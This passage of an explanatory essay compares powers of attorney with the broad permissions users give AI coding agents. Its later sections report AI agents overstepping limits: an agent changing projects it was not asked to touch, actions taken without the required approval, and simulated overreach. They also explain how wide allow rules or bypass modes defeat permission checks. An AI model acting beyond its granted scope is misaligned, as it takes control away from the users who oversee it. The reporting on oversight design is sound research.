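The agent may have been trying to carry out Ho's plan, but he had also used an amendment to make himself a successor trustee alongside a bank. A judge, who has to identify the evidence, can resolve the ambiguity more safely than he could. The drawback is a lawsuit that was still going on almost four years later.

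In *Bass v. Bogle* (2024), a Texas case reported by the National Law Review, a husband acting as his wife's agent had replaced her trust's successor trustee and changed who would receive the property at her death. The court upheld the change of trustee, because her power of attorney explicitly let him choose trustees, but not the change of recipients. Under that approach, Linda Perosi might have won on the wording of her form, without relying on the theory that she was her father's alter ego.

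New York has not abandoned *Perosi*. The Appellate Division, Second Department, cited it in *Matter of Castaldo v Mondiello* (2026), but only for the rule on beneficiaries' consent. The settlor in that case had signed for herself.

### When the second document adds a decision

The two-document rule works best when the documents come from different sources. If a lawyer drafted the widow's trust and she later filled in a power of attorney form herself, carelessly initialing the form can't change the trust. To let an agent amend the trust, she would have to add a clause to the trust itself, with her beneficiaries' names in front of her.

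The rule can also stop an agent whose power of attorney is explicit. Shanker (2024), in *Garner v. University of Texas at Austin*, describes a nephew whose uncle's power of attorney let him "amend any trust". While the uncle was incapacitated, the nephew replaced four charitable beneficiaries with himself, which would have brought him almost $3 million. The trust terms that Shanker quotes gave the uncle the power to amend and did not mention an agent, so in Florida the amendment would probably have failed on the documents alone. The District of Columbia court also held the amendment void, but only after examining whether the nephew had any reason to think his uncle would have wanted it.

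Requiring authority in a second document protects the client much less if one lawyer prepares both documents on the same day. Elder Needs Law's *Can my POA make changes to my Revocable Living Trust in Florida* explains Florida's rule to clients as a short series of steps for letting an agent amend the trust later. A law office can complete those steps with a stock clause in each template, and a client who misses the power in one document is unlikely to notice it in the other.

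In the earlier illustration, initials on a routine form raised the probability of a real decision only from 50 to 51 percent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that separately drafted trusts contain a matching clause for 60 percent of settlors who want their agent to have the power and 10 percent of those who never considered it. Finding the clause then multiplies the odds by six and raises the probability to about 86 percent. If one template supplies both clauses, everyone who has the first also has the second, so the probability stays at 51 percent. With separate drafting, however, 40 percent of the settlors who want their agent to have the power fail to grant it.

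Requiring authority in a second document can also give a second person the chance to check an agent's amendment. A bank serving as trustee already has the trust document and can see whether it allows the amendment. A clear rule makes this easier for the bank, because a trustee may be liable for unreasonably refusing an agent but must not blindly obey one either, as Rounds warns in *Amending Or Terminating The Revocable Inter Vivos Trust By Proxy*. Greenleaf Trust's *Agents Amending Trusts* (2026) advises settlors to address whether an agent may amend the trust in one of the documents, or preferably both. But families often make the same person agent and trustee. The nephew in *Garner* was also the successor trustee, so there was no independent trustee to check the amendment.

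The amendment form may not provide an independent check either. Ezel's *Hawaii Trust Amendment*, a template for sale, includes a preprinted statement that the trust and the power of attorney both authorize the agent to amend the trust. The statement cannot create authority that the documents lack, but a hurried trustee might rely on it instead of reading them.

An agent may avoid needing authority in a second document by creating a new trust. In a case before the Louisiana Second Circuit Court of Appeal (2025), an agent set up a trust and moved substantially all of the principal's property into it. The trial court approved, but the appeals court voided the transfers because they exceeded the agent's limited authority and conflicted with the principal's recorded wishes. Florida's extra condition would not have applied because there was no existing trust to amend. Property already in a trust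 is better protected, because an agent generally has to change or revoke that trust before moving the property elsewhere.

North Carolina limits what the agent can do with the power. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Exercise of settlor's powers with respect to revocable trust* requires express authority in only one of the two documents, but an agent's amendment "shall not alter the designation of beneficiaries to receive property on the settlor's death". For a revocable trust, this rule would let an expressly authorized agent replace a trustee, as Linda did, but would stop the nephew in *Garner* no matter how many documents named his power. The limit applies whether or not the settlor read the clause granting the power. It would probably also have stopped Robert Goetz's wife, even with express authority in both documents, although her husband had tried to sign the same amendment the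 day before.

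## Duties and limits that remain after an express grant

North Carolina's rule on trusts leaves the agent with the power but restricts how the agent can use it. An agent's duties can likewise restrict gifts that the principal has expressly authorized. These duties matter most when the documents have no defects, as in George Ferrara's case. His nephew held an express grant with initials beside it, and the trial judge found the form valid and Ferrara competent when he signed it.

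### George Ferrara's will and his nephew's form

In June 1999, Ferrara, a retired stockbroker living in Florida, signed a will leaving his whole estate to the Salvation Army, for a fund in his name that would support its work around Daytona Beach. *Matter of Ferrara* (Read, 2006) quotes the will's statement that it made no provision for any family member. He confirmed the will in August. Ferrara was single and childless, and his closest relatives were his brother John, his sister, and their children.

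In December Ferrara went into hospital, and John's son Dominick came to Florida. Dominick later testified that his uncle wanted to move to New York and asked him to get powers of attorney so that Dominick could look after his affairs. Dominick bought several forms at a stationery store, filled them in and gave them to Ferrara, who signed them before a notary. The forms apparently let Dominick and John write checks on Ferrara's accounts and sell his securities, house and car. Ferrara also took Dominick to his bank and gave him a bag of IBM stock certificates and certificates of deposit.

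The two flew to New York on January 15, 2000, and Ferrara, who was malnourished and had several serious chronic illnesses, went straight into an assisted living facility. Ten days later he signed the disputed form. Dominick had consulted a New York City lawyer about his uncle's wishes, and the lawyer provided the state's statutory form with a typed addition. The printed gift power covered only a spouse, descendants and parents, up to $10,000 each per year, so it did not allow gifts to a nephew. Ferrara initialed the typed sentence, which let the agents make gifts "without limitation in amount to John Ferrara and/or Dominick Ferrara".

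The notary, a lawyer who knew Dominick and his wife, attended at their request and gave Ferrara no legal advice. Ferrara read the form in front of her, but Dominick explained it to him, and she did not recall anyone using the word "gift".

Ferrara returned to the hospital on January 29 and died on February 12. In the roughly three weeks after the signing, Dominick transferred about $820,000 of his uncle's property to himself, including the IBM stock and about $300,000 in cash. He testified that Ferrara had repeatedly said he wanted Dominick to have all his assets. Nobody had written this down, and the only other person who had heard Ferrara say it was Dominick's wife, who had heard it once.

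Somebody had written the typed sentence for this family, so it was not boilerplate. But it is unclear whose decision it recorded, because Dominick had found the lawyer, obtained the form, explained it to his uncle and stood to receive the money.

### Why the initials did not settle the case

The Salvation Army asked the Surrogate's Court, which handles estates in New York, to order Dominick to return the property. Judge Weiner dismissed the claim in March 2004. According to FindLaw's *In re the Petition of the Salvation Army*, he explained that New York courts used to presume that an agent's gift to himself was improper unless the agent offered clear and convincing proof that the principal had intended it. In his view, amendments that took effect in 1997 ended the presumption wherever a power of attorney expressly allowed such gifts.

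The express words therefore shifted the burden of proof to the Salvation Army, which had to show that the gifts were invalid. The charity had not been present for any of the conversations, and the only witnesses to Ferrara's supposed wishes were Dominick and his wife.

The statute let an agent make gifts within the $10,000 limit only for purposes the agent reasonably considered to be in the principal's best interest. On Weiner's reading, an agent with unlimited authority did not have to meet that test. He seems to have noticed this odd result, and he suggested that the legislature extend the test to larger gifts.

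In *Matter of Ferrara* (2005), the New York Appellate Division, Second Department, affirmed the lower court's decision. The judges still recognized the presumption against gifts to the agent, but thought the form "specifically authorized such gifts". They added that there was competent evidence of Ferrara's approval.

The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, unanimously reversed in June 2006. Judge Read began with the structure of the statute, which placed the best-interest requirement in the section defining the printed gift power. Another section let a principal "supplement" that power with additional language that was consistent with the rest of the form. A typed sentence enlarging the power was therefore subject to the same requirement. She wrote that the legislature had allowed people to customize the form, but "not as an escape hatch from the statute's protections".

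The statute's history supported her reading. The $10,000 figure matched the federal gift tax exclusion at the time, which suggested that the legislature wanted to let agents continue a principal's tax and estate planning, not to provide a substitute for a will. New York courts had also long required agents to act with undivided loyalty.

Read interpreted "best interest" narrowly, limiting it to gifts that carry out the principal's financial, estate or tax plans. This excluded "unqualified generosity" to the agent, especially when the gifts left the principal almost destitute and contradicted a recent will. She sent the case back to the Surrogate's Court.

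Under this approach, a court does not have to decide whether Ferrara understood the sentence he initialed, which is a considerable advantage when the principal is dead and the main witness received the money. But the nephew would also have lost even if he was telling the truth. A competent man may change his mind about charity, and Ferrara may have become fond of the nephew who came to help him.

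But the rule restricted only what Dominick could do as agent. Ferrara could still have given away the stock himself or made a new will. On January 25 he was well enough to sign and initial several copies of a power of attorney, so he was probably well enough to sign a will too. A will would have required witnesses, and perhaps a conversation with a lawyer who was not acting for Dominick.

### A gift to a family foundation

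The best-interest test can also support a gift's validity. Elizabeth Rosenthal signed a durable power of attorney in September 2008, a year before New York began requiring its separate gifts rider, and named her daughter Erika as agent. The day before Elizabeth died, Erika transferred $2,360,406 from her mother's investment account to the Rolf and Elizabeth Rosenthal Family Foundation. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decided that the power of attorney did not authorize the transfer and that the transfer was not in Elizabeth's best interest, so the IRS counted the money in her taxable estate. Erika asked a state court to determine whether the transfer was valid.

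In *Matter of Rosenthal* (2025), four judges of the New York Appellate Division, Second Department, upheld the transfer without a trial. They acknowledged that it was "not clear" whether the document's gift provision explicitly authorized the transfer, but held that evidence of the principal's intent could make up for this. They found uncontradicted evidence that Elizabeth wanted the foundation to have the money and that the gift was in her best interest.

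This fits poorly with the requirement of an express grant, because the same opinion repeats the general rule that an agent may not make gifts without a specific provision. In *Casey*, Judge Phillips was willing to assume that the principal would have approved of her son's gifts but still refused to uphold them. If a family can use evidence of what the principal wanted to make up for missing words, the document matters less, and a dishonest agent has a reason to produce such evidence.

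*Rosenthal* is also a weak guide for harder cases. The opinion does not describe the evidence of Elizabeth's wishes or explain why the gift served her interest. The likely reasons are that she had almost no time left to need the money and that the foundation bore her name. No party argued that the transfer was invalid. The foundation and the state attorney general defended it, Erika did not oppose them, and the IRS was not a party. The judges accepted that their ruling would not bind the IRS, so the estate could still lose the tax dispute.

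### What a template can remove from the uniform Act

Read's decision depended partly on the wording of New York's statute. The 2006 Act has several protections that apply after an express grant, but a drafter can remove most of them with a sentence or two.

Section 201(b) bars agents other than the principal's ancestors, spouse and descendants from using their authority to benefit themselves, unless the power of attorney provides otherwise. The bar covers survivorship rights, beneficiary designations and disclaimers as well as gifts. It would have applied to Ferrara's brother and nephew, but the typed sentence naming them would have lifted it. It does not apply to the widow's son in the opening example, because he is her descendant.

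The default limit on gifts in section 217 applies to each recipient separately, so the total can still be large. If the widow's form had kept the limit, her son could have given $19,000 each to himself, his wife and their three children, or $95,000 a year. The section also requires the agent to follow the principal's known objectives. If the agent does not know them, the gifts must be in her best interest, considering factors such as:

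- the value and nature of her property
- her foreseeable obligations and need for support
- taxes
- her eligibility for public benefits
- her history of making gifts

Under section 201(d), the document can override any part of section 217. The widow's form allows gifts "of any size", which removes the dollar limit. Those words do not clearly remove the factors, but a more thorough template could exclude the whole section.

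Section 114(b) adds duties to act loyally, avoid conflicts of interest, act with care, keep records and try to preserve the principal's estate plan. A power of attorney can change or omit any of them. The duty to preserve the estate plan is weak because it covers only what the agent actually knows about the plan. Dominick Ferrara testified that his uncle never mentioned a will and that he found none among the papers he brought from Florida. An agent who avoids asking about a will may therefore have a better defense than one who reads it. Omitting the duty to keep records may do more harm, since a court may need those records to trace the money.

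Only the three duties in section 114(a) apply "notwithstanding provisions in the power of attorney". The agent must act within the authority granted, act in good faith (defined as "honesty in fact"), and follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them. An agent who does not know her expectations must act in her best interest. NCCUSL confirms in its comment that these duties remain even when the principal expressly grants an extraordinary power. They are therefore the main safeguard for acts such as changing a life insurance beneficiary, for which the Act sets no financial limit.

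Under section 115, a clause excusing the agent from liability does not protect an agent who acted dishonestly or from an improper motive, or who recklessly disregarded the principal's best interest or what the document was meant to achieve. The clause also fails if the agent got it into the document by abusing a relationship of trust with the principal.

| Protection | Can a stock clause remove it? |
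|---|---|
| Bar on an unrelated agent's self-benefit, section 201(b) | Yes |
| Limit and factors for gifts, section 217 | Yes |
| Loyalty, care, records and preserving the estate plan, section 114(b) | Yes |
| Known expectations or best interest, good faith, and staying within the authority granted, section 114(a) | No |
| Liability for dishonest or reckless breaches, section 115 | No |

In *Ferrara*, Read asked whether the gifts served the principal's best interest, which she defined by reference to his plans. Section 114(a) of the uniform Act puts the principal's known expectations first, because its drafters thought this would better protect an incapacitated person's self-determination. Under the Act, the gifts might stand if a judge believed Dominick's testimony and thought the expectation he described was reasonable for a sick man who still had bills to pay.

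The Act gives more weight to unusual wishes, but it can leave a court relying on the word of the person who benefited. A template might also indirectly affect how section 114(a) applies, by stating that the principal expects the agent to use the gift power for personal benefit. The drafters recommend writing down expectations that could conflict with the principal's best interest, which is sensible if the principal dictates the sentence herself. But a preprinted sentence she never noticed is poor evidence of what she expected, and an agent who watched her sign without reading can hardly claim to have learned her wishes from it.

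### Consent under the Restatement of Agency

General agency law has its own test for consent to disloyal conduct, set out in section 8.06 of the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Restatements are summaries of common-law rules published by the American Law Institute, an organization of lawyers, judges and scholars. They are not statutes, but courts often follow them. Under section 8.06, a principal's consent excuses conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duty of loyalty only if two sets of conditions are met.

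First, when obtaining the consent, the agent must have acted in good faith, dealt fairly with the principal and disclosed every material fact that the agent knew or should have known would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. Second, the consent must cover either a specific act or transaction, or a named type of act that one would reasonably expect in the normal course of the relationship.

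A mother can therefore agree in advance to equal yearly gifts to her four children, including the one who is her agent, but a clause releasing the agent from all duties of loyalty does not identify any type of act. The Restatement's official comment, which Vice Chancellor Laster quotes in *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich*, a 2023 Delaware decision, calls such a release "not likely to be enforceable". The comment explains that a broad release may not reflect "an adequately informed judgment" and would expose the principal to exploitation she could not have foreseen. The agent must prove that the consent met the conditions.

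Laster used agency law as an analogy in a dispute between investors. Some venture capital funds had promised not to sue over a particular kind of company sale. He thought the promise would pass the Restatement's test because the funds were sophisticated investors who knew what kind of sale they were agreeing to. The widow knew much less about what her son might do.

The words "gifts of any size to the agent" are harder to classify than a general release. They name a type of act, and modest gifts to a son are an ordinary part of managing a parent's money, but it is much less ordinary for him to take the house his mother lives in. If he helped her with the form, he would also have to show that he told her she could lose the house under the clause. Dominick Ferrara would have faced a similar difficulty because the notary did not recall any mention of gifts.

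In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who was responsible for the Restatement's text as its reporter, explains why the test is so demanding. She compares consent to disloyalty with consent to a physical injury, which is valid only if the person was actually willing to undergo the injury. Someone who agrees to a fistfight has not agreed to have a finger bitten off. Similarly, a principal who agrees to have an agent has not agreed to everything that agent might do. DeMott adds that an agent cannot defend a disloyal act by arguing that the principal would have consented if asked.

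The test has two weaknesses. First, an agent need not disclose facts that the principal has indicated she does not want to know, so a template could include such a statement. The agent would still have to deal fairly with her, and her consent would still have to be specific. Second, the test may conflict with the uniform Act, which allows a document to alter the duty of loyalty without requiring disclosure. Common-law rules supplement the Act only where the Act does not displace them, and a court could decide that section 114(b) displaces this one. The mandatory duties would apply either way.

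DeMott also describes how a contract can put an act outside the agent's fiduciary role, so that the act needs no consent. In *Kohler v. Leslie Hindman, Inc.* (1996), the owners of a painting attributed to Théodore Rousseau gave it to an auction house to sell. The auction house secretly promised a doubtful collector that he could return the painting if an expert rejected the attribution. He bought it and returned it after an expert did so. The owners lost because their contract gave the auction house "sole discretion" to cancel a sale that might create liability. The court held that the auction house did not have to tell them about its promise.

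A drafter might try similar wording in a power of attorney by declaring that gifts to the agent fall outside the agency. This should not work under the uniform Act, because section 114(a) applies whatever the document provides. The argument is also weak at common law, because the widow's son could transfer her house only as her agent, whereas an auction house has its own liabilities and contractual rights to protect.

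### The fixed limit in England and Wales

In England and Wales, the wording of the document cannot authorize a large gift at all. The equivalent of a durable power there is a lasting power of attorney, and English law calls the principal the "donor" and the agent the "attorney". Section 12 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows an agent to make only two kinds of gift:

1. Presents on customary occasions, such as births, weddings and their anniversaries, to people related to or connected with the principal. The agent can be one of them.
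2. Gifts to a charity that the principal supported or might have been expected to support.

The value of each gift must be reasonable in the circumstances, particularly given the size of the principal's estate. A principal can restrict the authority to make gifts but "can't expand those powers", according to *Giving gifts* (updated February 2026), guidance from the Office of the Public Guardian, which registers powers of attorney.

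English judges have applied the limit even when the principal clearly wanted something else. In a 2011 case, summarized in Mental Health Law Online's *Re Careford*, the form allowed all the agents to make gifts to the principal's husband. The provision named one recipient and dealt separately with replacement agents, so it looks much more like a decision than a stock clause does. The judge still removed it, even though the form presented it as guidance.

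In 2019 Judge Hilder confirmed that a principal cannot instruct an agent to make gifts beyond section 12. The Office of the Public Guardian says that a principal may still record a preference that her money should benefit someone else, which the agent must consider but need not follow. Payments to maintain someone the principal has some obligation to support, such as a spouse, do not count as gifts. 39 Essex Chambers' *Re Various Lasting Powers of Attorney* notes that the decision somewhat widened the class of payments outside section 12. A family can therefore still argue about what counts as a gift, as the Maika family did in New York. Hilder said that an agent should ask a court before making a payment that creates a conflict of interest for the agent if the principal neither recorded her wishes nor showed them while she had capacity.

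Larger gifts need permission from the Court of Protection, which decides matters for people who lack mental capacity. Section 23(4) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets the court authorize them. The official explanatory note, *Section 12*, gives tax planning for an older person with substantial assets as a possible reason to do so. In most applications, the principal becomes a party to the case and a public lawyer called the Official Solicitor represents her. The Official Solicitor investigates whether the gift is in her best interests and may arrange to meet her.

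The guidance warns that giving away a house, a share of one or the proceeds of its sale is almost certainly outside an agent's powers, whatever the principal said while she had capacity. Mondaq's *High Court ruling highlights the importance of understanding your powers* describes *Chandler v Lombardi* (2022), in which an agent made an unauthorized gift of a house. The judge held the transfer void, so the land register could be corrected to show Ms. Chandler as the sole owner again. That would not have been possible if the transfer had only been voidable (valid until a court set it aside). The agent's ignorance of the rule was no defense. Kingsley Napley's *Making gifts and providing for others’ needs* (2025) says an agent who makes an unauthorized gift may also lose the role, have to return the money at once or be referred to the police.

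In England, the widow's initials beside the gift power would have made no difference. Her son would have needed a judge's permission to take the house, and nobody would have had to work out what she was thinking when she signed. Requiring a judge's permission protects a principal who signed without thinking far better than any American rule on wording does.

The restriction is worse for a principal who did think about what to authorize. Douglas, the client in Whitton's model interview, wanted his wife to have unlimited authority to even out what their children received. An English form could not give her that authority, and she would need the court's approval for anything larger than a reasonable present. Under English law, Elizabeth Rosenthal's gift might have qualified as a charitable donation if her estate was large enough. Otherwise her daughter would have needed the court's permission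 before making the transfer, which she completed with one day to spare.

Under the English rule, a principal with capacity can still make gifts herself, but she cannot arrange in advance for her agent to make large gifts after she loses capacity. The American drafters thought this option important enough to preserve despite the risk. English law leaves the decision to a judge, who can consider her recorded wishes but must also consider whether she can afford the gift.

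### Review after the money has gone

American courts usually enforce an agent's duties only after someone complains. Section 116 of the uniform Act lets many people ask a court to review the agent's conduct, including the principal's descendants, caregivers and beneficiaries, and a bank asked to accept the document. Under section 117, an agent who breaks the rules must restore the lost value and repay any legal fees taken from the principal's property.

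The Salvation Army would have been on that list, but it learned of Ferrara's will only after his death, when a Florida doctor with an unpaid bill contacted the lawyer who had drafted it. When Dominick testified, he still owned the IBM stock but could not recall what had happened to any of the $300,000 in cash. The Court of Appeals ruled more than six years after the transfers.

A relative who suspects wrongdoing may also struggle to find evidence. While the principal is alive, only she, a guardian or other fiduciary acting for her, or a protective agency can demand the agent's accounts without a court order. The widow's daughter would have to go to court or persuade an agency to investigate. NCCUSL kept this list short to protect the principal's financial privacy. The restriction makes sense while she can check the accounts herself, but after she loses capacity it mostly protects the agent.

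The Act also requires a court to dismiss a complaint if the principal asks it to, unless she lacks the capacity to revoke the agent's authority. The rule respects her right to be generous with her own money, but it also helps an agent who has persuaded a frail but competent parent that the rest of the family is greedy.

The bank is unlikely to stop the transfer. Under section 119, it can rely on a notarized power of attorney unless the employee handling the transaction actually knows that the agent is misusing it. An employee who sees an express power to make unlimited gifts and a large payment to the agent may suspect misuse, but the bank can still rely on the document.

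A duty can provide little protection if few breaches lead to a remedy. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone notices half of all improper gifts, sues over half of those, and recovers on average 60 percent of the money in the cases brought. The expected recovery is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 15 percent of what the agents took. A stricter duty might help more challengers win, but it would not help in the three-quarters of cases that never reach a court.

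A fixed limit, which no clause can lift, can stop a transfer before it happens, because a bank or land registry can see that the transfer exceeds it. A legislature could apply such a limit only to gifts to the agent and require a judge's approval for larger ones. The widow's son would then need approval to take the house, and Dominick Ferrara to take the stock, while Douglas's wife could continue to help the children. The rule would be hardest on honest spouses, who are often both the agent and the person the principal most wants to provide for. They may need to move property into their own names quickly when one spouse enters a nursing home.

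## How users come to allow an AI agent everything

Most people sign few powers of attorney, but someone who uses an AI agent to write software may have to approve dozens of actions in an afternoon. Users approve nearly every request, and many choose settings that turn off most of the requests. They do this even though each request usually covers much less than a line on a statutory form and arrives just before the action, which ought to give them a better chance of making a real decision.

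An AI agent combines a language model with ordinary software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as editing a file or running a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that one session may include hundreds of operations, all with the user's own access to the computer. Before carrying out an action, the software may show a permission prompt, which lets the user approve or refuse the action.

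### Android's move away from a single list

Asking for permission just before each action was a remedy for an earlier kind of blanket grant. When a user installed an app, early Android phones listed everything the app could do, such as reading contacts or sending text messages. The user had to accept the whole list or do without the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the list during installation. Only 3 percent of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

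Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions, such as the camera or location, while they are running. A user can refuse one and keep the app. Google later added an option to allow access only once. The phone still grants less sensitive permissions, including internet access, at installation.

This change separated decisions that the old list had bundled together. A phone app needs only a few permissions and usually asks for each one once, but an AI agent chooses new actions as it works, so asking about each one can mean prompting the user every few seconds.

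### From one approval to a standing permission

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code, its AI agent for programming, has a Manual mode in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. For example, before running a project's tests, it shows the user the command `npm test`, and the user can answer "Yes", "No" or "Yes, and don't ask again". The last answer saves an allow rule, a setting that approves a class of actions in advance. This rule covers `npm test` with any additions, in every later session on the same project. An approval to edit files, by contrast, lasts at most until the session ends.

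Users can also write allow rules themselves, with an asterisk standing for any text. Bypass mode goes further and skips almost all prompts. Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the AI agent cannot cause damage. One of the settings that turns it on is called "dangerously-skip-permissions", which at least warns the user.

An AI agent can also gain access to an online service through an account token, a string of characters that works like a password. The service determines what the token allows, and the AI agent's own settings cannot change that.

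| Form of permission | What the user does | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Approves one action | That action |
| "Don't ask again" | Chooses a longer-lasting answer on a prompt | Similar actions, sometimes in every later session on the project |
| Allow rule written by hand | Adds a pattern to the settings | Every command that fits the pattern |
| Bypass mode | Changes one setting | Nearly every action in the session |
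| Account token | Supplies a token, or leaves one where the AI agent can find it | Whatever the online service lets the token do |

### How permission to run Python covers everything

A user who is tired of approving Python commands might write a rule that allows any command beginning with `python`. That command runs whatever program it is given, so the AI agent can write a new program and run it without asking for approval. The program can delete the user's files, send them to a website or start any other program on the computer. In practice, the rule lets the agent do anything the user could do, even though it names only one tool.

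A rule like this can also undo the user's other restrictions. Zhong and colleagues point out that blocking the usual deletion command does not stop a Python program from deleting the same file. Anthropic gives a similar example with devbox, a tool that runs other commands in a prepared environment. A rule that allows `devbox run` followed by anything also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, a command for deleting a folder and its contents. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`, but users can follow this advice only if they know which programs can start other programs.

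The wording of a prompt can also lead a user to approve more than the task needs. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which the user had asked to replace one word in one file. The prompt showed a dense script and included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit other files too.

Even a single approval can cover more than the user sees. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. The short labels on a statutory power of attorney form can also cover more than the signer sees. Claude Code now offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that answer would allow. This makes accidental grants less likely, but users can still write a broad rule by hand.

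### Five commercial products

In *How Agents Ask for Permission* (July 2026), Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 research proposals for letting users control an AI agent's permissions and tested five commercial products: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex and two modes of ChatGPT. The products tended either to prompt users often or to have a separate model decide whether an action may run, with little information or control for the user.

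ChatGPT's ordinary mode required approval for every action that needed a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking for approval, although the ordinary mode needed permission to do so. A user could therefore make a blanket grant just by switching to agent mode.

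The labels were not always reliable either. With Claude set to "Needs approval", the researchers saw it create an email draft without asking. They also could not find a way to withdraw folder access within the Claude Cowork app. New sessions started without the permission, but a reopened session still had it. Someone who had approved access in a hurry and regretted it could take it back only by changing the operating system's settings or uninstalling the app.

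The research proposals have a similar gap. Twelve of the 21 try to reduce the work of specifying permissions, but only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Two of those six allow changes only between sessions. The researchers could not inspect the commercial products' code, and companies may have changed the products since the tests in May and June.

### Approvals, plans and settings

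Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 percent. But users rejected 39 percent of plans, in which Claude describes the work it proposes to do.

The company concludes that many users are probably clicking without reviewing each command. The approval rate alone does not show this, because if three commands in every thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.7 percent of all commands. The contrast with plans is stronger evidence, but rejecting a plan does not mean the same thing as rejecting a command. According to Anthropic, a user who chooses "No, keep planning" can tell Claude what to change. Many of the rejections are probably requests for a better plan.

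Approving a plan can also change the session's permission mode. The first "yes" option usually switches the session to automated review. If the user started the session with bypass mode enabled, the same option turns on bypass mode and ends the prompts for the rest of the session. Even a user who reads the plan carefully could easily overlook this change.

The settings data are better evidence of blanket grants. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any shell command and another 43 percent had rules for Python or similar programs that were "essentially equivalent in practice". Anthropic does not make clear whether these percentages are of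 all active users or only of those who had written rules. The share of active users who had in effect allowed everything was about 48 percent in the first case and about 24 percent in the second.

Anthropic also found that 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, but this figure combines a blanket grant with what may be a narrow one. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25 percent, is a clearer measure. Some of those sessions may have run in isolated environments, as Anthropic recommends, but the company does not report how many.

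Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was making automated review the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly. It has since made automated review the usual starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. This mode ignores the broadest allow rules but leaves them in the user's settings, so they take effect again if the user switches to another mode.

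### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested users' attention more directly in a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

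Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers caught only six that it allowed. The rest of the results follow by subtraction:

| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
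| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Automated review's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but Anthropic does not report whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

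The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. A developer might look harder at a command that threatened months of work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The comparison with automated review is also incomplete. A system could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless ones automated review blocked in this study.

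The study is therefore good evidence that people miss dangerous requests among routine ones, but the rate in ordinary work may differ from 13.6 percent. If users approve 97 percent of harmless commands and 86 percent of dangerous ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a command is harmless by only about 1.1. The approval is then nearly as uninformative as initials on a form where almost everyone initials every line.

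People did much better in an August 2026 experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants had no professional software background and supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task the user had given. The 34 participants who decided on every action separately refused 60 percent of the overreach and spent an average of about eight seconds per decision.

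The participants probably did better because the session was short, the prompts described the actions in ordinary language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. A developer, by contrast, may see hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one. Even under these favorable conditions, the participants approved 40 percent of the overreaching actions.

### Why practitioners approve

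For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

The interviewees' reasons were mostly practical. One said that careful review defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. A third, with three hours to deliver a piece of work, would read nothing and only test the result. Many paid more attention to some requests than others, and 77 percent of the survey respondents said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

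Some blanket grants were deliberate. Eighty-two percent of respondents were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some interviewees approved nearly everything but kept passwords or sensitive code off-limits. A developer who turns on bypass mode after making a disposable copy of a project has considered what could go wrong, while another may turn it on simply to stop the interruptions. The setting is the same either way, just as a power of attorney can have the same wording whether or not the signer considered the risks.

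Salerno and colleagues therefore warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a system that learns from them could turn approvals given out of fatigue into a permanent rule. A deliberate grant can also allow more than the user expected. One interviewee gave an AI agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change only one project, but it also changed others.

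The survey answers come from volunteers describing their own behavior, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness. Seventy percent said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Anthropic's experiment.

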